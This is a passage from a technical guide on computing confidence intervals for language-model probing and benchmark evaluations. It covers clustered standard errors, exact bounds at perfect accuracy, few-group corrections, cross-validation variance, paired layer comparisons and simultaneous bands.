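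SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score of row *i*, s̄ is the mean score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different rows in the same group. If such rows tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below is a rough estimate of ρ from the average group size. The estimate is probably too high for DROP if the number of questions varies widely between passages.

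| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE ÷ independent SE | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 questions, each in ten languages | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 0.1 |

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary except for complicated samples or scores. AUROC is such a score because it compares pairs of rows instead of averaging over single rows. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that computes clustered and paired intervals from a table of scored items, and out-of-fold predictions are easy to put in that form.

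### When clustering hardly matters

If nearly every group has only one row, resampling groups is almost the same as resampling rows. Yen tested the NQ-Swap probe on claims that contradicted a biography, and the 67 positive examples came from biographies of 63 people. The 95% interval for the AUROC at layer 20 was 0.866 to 0.939 when resampling people and 0.863 to 0.940 when resampling claims. (Both come from the earlier probe with the row-level split, but that does not affect the comparison.)

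If four people supplied two positive claims each, even perfect correlation would give the positives a design effect of only 1.12 and widen the interval by about 6%. The clustered interval is slightly narrower, but a difference this small can come from random variation in the 2,000 resamples. The faithful claims come in larger groups, but there are many more of them, so most of the uncertainty in the AUROC probably comes from the 67 positives.

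Clustering can also make little difference when groups are larger but the results within them are uncorrelated. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) copied hidden states between a model's runs on two versions of a bar chart and measured how far this restored the original answer. Copying the region where the bar's height had changed restored more than copying the unchanged part of the bar. For Qwen2.5-VL, the difference was 0.455, with an interval of 0.430 to 0.478 when resampling questions and 0.431 to 0.478 when resampling charts. The 500 questions came from a pool of about 5,900 questions about 500 charts. If they were selected randomly, a typical question shared its chart with about one other, so high correlation could have widened the interval by about 40%. Taking the difference between the two results for each question probably removed most of what questions about the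 same chart had in common.

### Intervals at 100% accuracy

Probes on three of Shalankin's five models reach 100% accuracy at the best layer. The bootstrap can't show how uncertain these accuracies are, because every saved prediction is correct. Every resample therefore scores 100%, and the interval has zero width whether the bootstrap resamples versions, images or cities. Niu and colleagues reported such an interval, 1.000 [1.000, 1.000], for an accuracy measured on 500 sets of charts. The normal approximation also gives a zero-width interval, because its standard error is zero.

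An exact bound is easy to calculate. If a share *q* of all units contain an error, the chance of finding none in *n* independent units is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large *n*, this is close to 3/n. The two-sided methods in the table, Clopper-Pearson and Wilson, have higher upper limits because half of their 5% is for errors in the other direction.

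| Unit | Number without an error | One-sided exact bound | Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | Wilson, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 4,200 | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Image | 700 | 0.43% | 0.53% | 0.55% |
| City | 14 | 19% | 23% | 22% |

The 0.43% bound for images applies to the share of images with an error in any of their six versions, so it also bounds the share of wrong versions. The 19% bound for cities applies to the share of cities with at least one error among 300 versions, which could still mean very few errors overall. The city bound also assumes that the 14 cities are a random sample and that the probe trains on images from each new city. For the street images, 0.43% is the most useful bound, although choosing the best layer makes it slightly too low.

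The bootstrap is also unreliable when there are only one or two errors. The best probe for Gemma-4-E4B made one error in 4,200 versions. A resample contains this error about once on average and rarely more than three times, so the bootstrap interval runs from 99.93% to 100%. The Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 99.87%, nearly twice as far below 100%, and excludes 100% because the probe made an error.

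The Clopper-Pearson interval is built from exact binomial probabilities. It guarantees at least 95% coverage for independent units and usually gives more, at the cost of extra width. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy from which the observed score is less than 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy. It therefore keeps its width at a perfect score. Its coverage averages close to 95% but can fall below that for particular accuracies. If the probe got seven of the 700 images wrong in every version, the intervals would be:

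| Method | 95% interval for an accuracy of 99% |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 98.26% to 99.74% |
| Wilson | 97.95% to 99.51% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.95% to 99.60% |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations, instead of the normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). In simulations with 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, the normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. The paper does not object to the normal approximation with thousands of independent questions, so its disagreement with Miller is mostly about small benchmarks. For grouped data, the effective sample size is often closer to the number of groups than to the number of rows.

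### Too few groups

The cluster bootstrap needs enough groups to estimate how much groups differ. Qiu tested this with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many versions of each maths problem from a template. Each simulated evaluation had 100 problems from between 10 and 100 templates. The table shows the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across 1,000 draws and the coverage of two kinds of 95% interval.

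| Templates | Standard deviation, in points | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The cluster bootstrap is much better than treating problems as independent, but with ten templates its confidence intervals still miss the true value three times as often as they should. Qiu drew 40 tasks from eight, four, two or one code repositories in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true value 91%, 82%, 53% and 0% of the time, respectively.

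With one repository, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. With two, a resample contains the first twice, the second twice, or each once, so the interval runs from one repository's score to the other's. It contains the true value only if one score is above that value and the other is below it, which happens about half the time.

A simple correction helps when the number of groups is moderate. For *G* groups of equal size, the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √((G − 1)/G), so the correction divides it by that factor. It also replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with the larger value from Student's t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. Together, these changes widen the interval by about 14% for 14 groups and 58% for five.

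More refined methods include CR2 and the *wild cluster bootstrap*. CR2 is a version of the clustered standard error that corrects for the fact that each group pulls the overall average towards its own score, which makes its deviation from that average too small. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every group and tests a hypothesised accuracy by randomly flipping the sign of each group's deviation from it. The interval contains every accuracy that the test does not reject. With five groups, there are only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 6%, and the test cannot reject any accuracy at the 5% level. With 14 groups, there are 16,384 patterns.

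All these methods have to estimate the variation between groups from the sample itself. Qiu instead estimated ρ from other data and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For GSM-Symbolic, a pilot on the templates of 15 other questions gave a typical ρ of 0.74, and coverage rose to between 93% and 98%. For SWE-bench, estimating ρ from the published results of ten earlier systems gave coverage of 94% to 95%, even for evaluations with a single repository. A probing study could estimate ρ from an earlier dataset with the same kind of groups.

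The correction worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Estimates of ρ for this score ranged from 0 to 0.61, and coverage was 76% with ten templates. A correction that works for accuracy may therefore fail for AUROC, which is also not a simple average.

Another option is the Bayesian model used by Bowyer and colleagues, which gives each group its own accuracy, drawn from a distribution around the overall accuracy, and estimates both the overall accuracy and the spread between groups. In their simulations of small grouped datasets, this was the only method with correct coverage, and intervals from clustered standard errors contained the true accuracy too rarely. The Bayesian model had an advantage because the simulated data came from the distributions it assumes. With data from other distributions, its coverage was generally still at least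 as good as that of the normal approximation.

### Variation from training and from the folds

Resampling saved predictions keeps the probes fixed, so the interval shows how much the score would vary if the same probes were tested on new rows. It omits the variation from training the probes on different rows and from assigning rows to different folds.

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) describes two ways that each row affects the score. The effect is direct when a probe predicts the row's label, and indirect when the row helps train probes that predict other rows. For example, an unusual image in fold 1 can change the predictions for folds 2 to 5, because the probes for those folds trained on it. Bootstrapping the saved predictions captures only the direct effect.

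The result is a correlation between errors even when the rows themselves are independent. For *n* rows in *k* folds of equal size, the variance of the average error is

variance = a₁/n + (n/k − 1)·a₂/n + (n − n/k)·a₃/n

where a₁ is the variance of one row's error, a₂ is the covariance between the errors of two rows in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance for rows in different folds. The usual standard error assumes that a₂ and a₃ are zero. Bengio and Grandvalet, who derived this formula in 2004, also proved that no method can estimate the variance without bias from a single run of cross-validation unless it makes further assumptions about the data. One run shows how much the errors differ from each other, but a shift that raises all of them equally leaves those differences unchanged.

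The missing correlation can matter even when it is tiny. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, simulated a dataset with 90 rows and 1,000 input columns, only four of which affected the label, and fitted a form of logistic regression that sets many weights to zero. Intervals meant to miss the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet that target. An average correlation of about 0.02 between the errors of any two rows is enough to cause this, because each row's error is correlated with those of 89 others, as if the whole dataset were one large group.

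Their remedy is also called *nested cross-validation*, but its purpose is to estimate uncertainty instead of choosing a layer:

1. Hold out one fold, run cross-validation on the others, and record its average error.
2. Train on all the other folds together, and record the average error on the held-out fold.
3. Square the difference between the two averages. Part of this difference arises only because the held-out fold is small, so subtract the estimated variance of its average.
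4. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions into folds (200 in the simulations), and average the results.

The average estimates the mean squared error of the cross-validated score, and the square root of this average replaces the standard error. The table shows how often 90% intervals did not contain the error rate of a classifier trained on all the rows.

| Rows, columns | Ordinary interval missed | Nested interval missed | Nested width ÷ ordinary width |
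|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 20 (weak signal) | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| 100, 20 (stronger signal) | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
| 90, 1,000 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| 200, 1,000 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| 90, 1,000 (correlated columns) | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |

For grouped data, every split in this procedure has to keep groups whole, and the variance in step 3 has to come from differences between groups.

Bates and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average accuracy of models trained on many similar training sets better than it estimates the accuracy of the final model, trained on all the available data. In their simulations with logistic regression, the cross-validation score was only weakly related to whether a particular classifier was better or worse than average. Cross-validation therefore suits a claim about a layer, which should not depend on one training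 set. Anyone who intends to use a particular probe should test it on groups not used to train it.

Intervals from saved predictions are sometimes valid. Bayle and colleagues showed in 2020 that, with enough data and a stable training method, a similar interval is valid for the average performance of the *k* classifiers from that run. It does not account for how results would vary with other training sets. For Shalankin's number probe, that variation is probably small in the late layers, where almost any set of 560 images would produce a nearly perfect probe. The rating probe, which has far more weights than training rows, is closer to the simulations in which the ordinary interval failed.

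O'Connell and Speiser divide the variance of a cross-validation estimate into *sampling variance*, which comes from the choice of data, and *split noise*, which comes from the random folds. Repeating cross-validation with new random folds reduces only the split noise. In *k*-fold cross-validation, split noise is already small for averages such as accuracy, because each row is used once for testing and k − 1 times for training. The standard deviation over 50 fold assignments is therefore not a standard error for new data and can be much too small.

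Repetition is more useful for AUROC. Computing AUROC separately in each fold compares each positive row only with the negative rows in that fold, so the result depends more on the fold assignment, especially with many folds. The theory assumes independent observations, which for grouped data would mean treating whole groups as the observations. This is simplest if the groups are the same size.

### Resampling before making the folds

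Resampling the dataset and then running the whole cross-validation on each resample includes the variation from training, but it inflates the score if copies of a row can end up in different folds, as with the duplicated vectors in Zolfaghari's study. In a resample of *n* rows, each row has on average one other copy. With five random folds, the chance that a test row has no copy in training is e^(−0.8), or 45%, so 55% of test rows have at least one. A probe that had learned nothing general could be right about 78% of the time on a two-class task.

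Resampling whole images does not prevent this if each copy of an image receives a new identifier, because `GroupKFold` would then treat the copies as unrelated. The safe procedure is:

1. Draw whole groups with replacement, and keep the original identifier on every copy.
2. Make the folds by the original identifier, so that all copies of a group share a fold.
3. Repeat all scaling, layer selection and training inside these folds.
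4. Compute the score, and start again with a new resample.

The scores from this procedure tend to be too low, because a resample contains only about 63% of the original groups. With 700 images, each probe would train on about 354 distinct images instead of 560. The spread of the scores is therefore more useful than their average, and the analyst can use it as a standard error around the original score. This standard error is approximate, because probes trained on fewer images may also vary more.

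The procedure also takes far more computation. For the 37 recorded layers of Qwen3-VL-4B, 1,000 resamples with five folds require training 185,000 probes, compared with 185 for one ordinary run. A few hundred resamples at one layer, chosen in advance, would be enough to show whether training adds much to the uncertainty.

### Comparing two layers

Two layers can differ reliably even when their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose two probes each predict the same 1,000 independent rows:

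| | Layer B right | Layer B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A right | 820 | 50 |
| Layer A wrong | 30 | 100 |

The probe on layer A scores 87% and the probe on layer B scores 85%, with separate intervals of about ±2.1 and ±2.2 points. The probes agree on 920 rows, which contribute nothing to the difference between their scores. Using only the 80 rows where they disagree gives a difference of 2.0 ± 1.7 points, which excludes zero. Treating the scores as independent would widen the interval to ±3.0 points, enough to include zero.

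A *paired bootstrap* takes this agreement into account:

1. Use the same grouped folds for both layers, and save both predictions for every row.
2. Draw whole groups with replacement.
3. Compute both layers' scores on the same resample, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat many times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

For accuracy, Miller gives an equivalent formula, which applies the clustered standard error to each row's difference in score.

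Yen reports an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 28 and 0.53 at layer 22 on the claims that restored or copied an altered year, a difference of 0.45 with an interval of 0.35 to 0.55. The interval is slightly too favourable because layer 28 had the highest AUROC of the 21 layers, but choosing the best layer cannot by itself produce a gap this large. The interval shows that the probe separates these claims better at layer 28 than at layer 22, but not that it detects conflict there.

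### Confidence bands for all layers

A curve of accuracy against depth often has a shaded 95% band. Niu and colleagues state that their bands are *pointwise*, meaning that each layer has its own 95% interval. With 37 layers, about two of these intervals would miss the true value on average. If the errors were independent across layers, the band would contain the whole true curve only 15% of the time. Errors in neighbouring layers are usually correlated, so the actual probability is higher, but still below 95%.

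A *simultaneous* band should contain the whole curve 95% of the time. The same grouped resamples can provide it:

1. In each resample, compute the score of every layer.
2. Divide each layer's distance from its original score by its bootstrap standard error, and record the largest result over all layers.
3. Find the value *c* that 95% of these maxima do not exceed.
4. Draw the band *c* standard errors above and below the original score at every layer.

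*c* would be about 1.96 for a single layer and about 3.2 for 37 layers with independent errors. Correlation between layers brings it closer to 1.96. Any layer that scores 100% has a standard error of zero, so it needs an exact bound instead.

A pointwise interval is enough for a layer chosen in advance, but a claim about the whole curve, such as that accuracy stays above chance at every layer after the tenth, requires a simultaneous band. To claim that one layer is better than all the others, the analyst should compute a simultaneous band for the paired differences between its score and each of the other layers' scores, because a band around the individual scores doesn't account for how much the layers' results agree.

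Permutation tests can use the maximum over layers too. Yen shuffled the labels of the claims 2,000 times and each time recorded the strongest separation at any of the 21 layers. No shuffle produced a separation as strong as the real labels did, so the p-value was 1/2,001, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles. This is strong evidence that the probe's scores differ between the two kinds of claim at some layer, but only the comparison with random directions tests whether training on NQ-Swap contributed to that difference.
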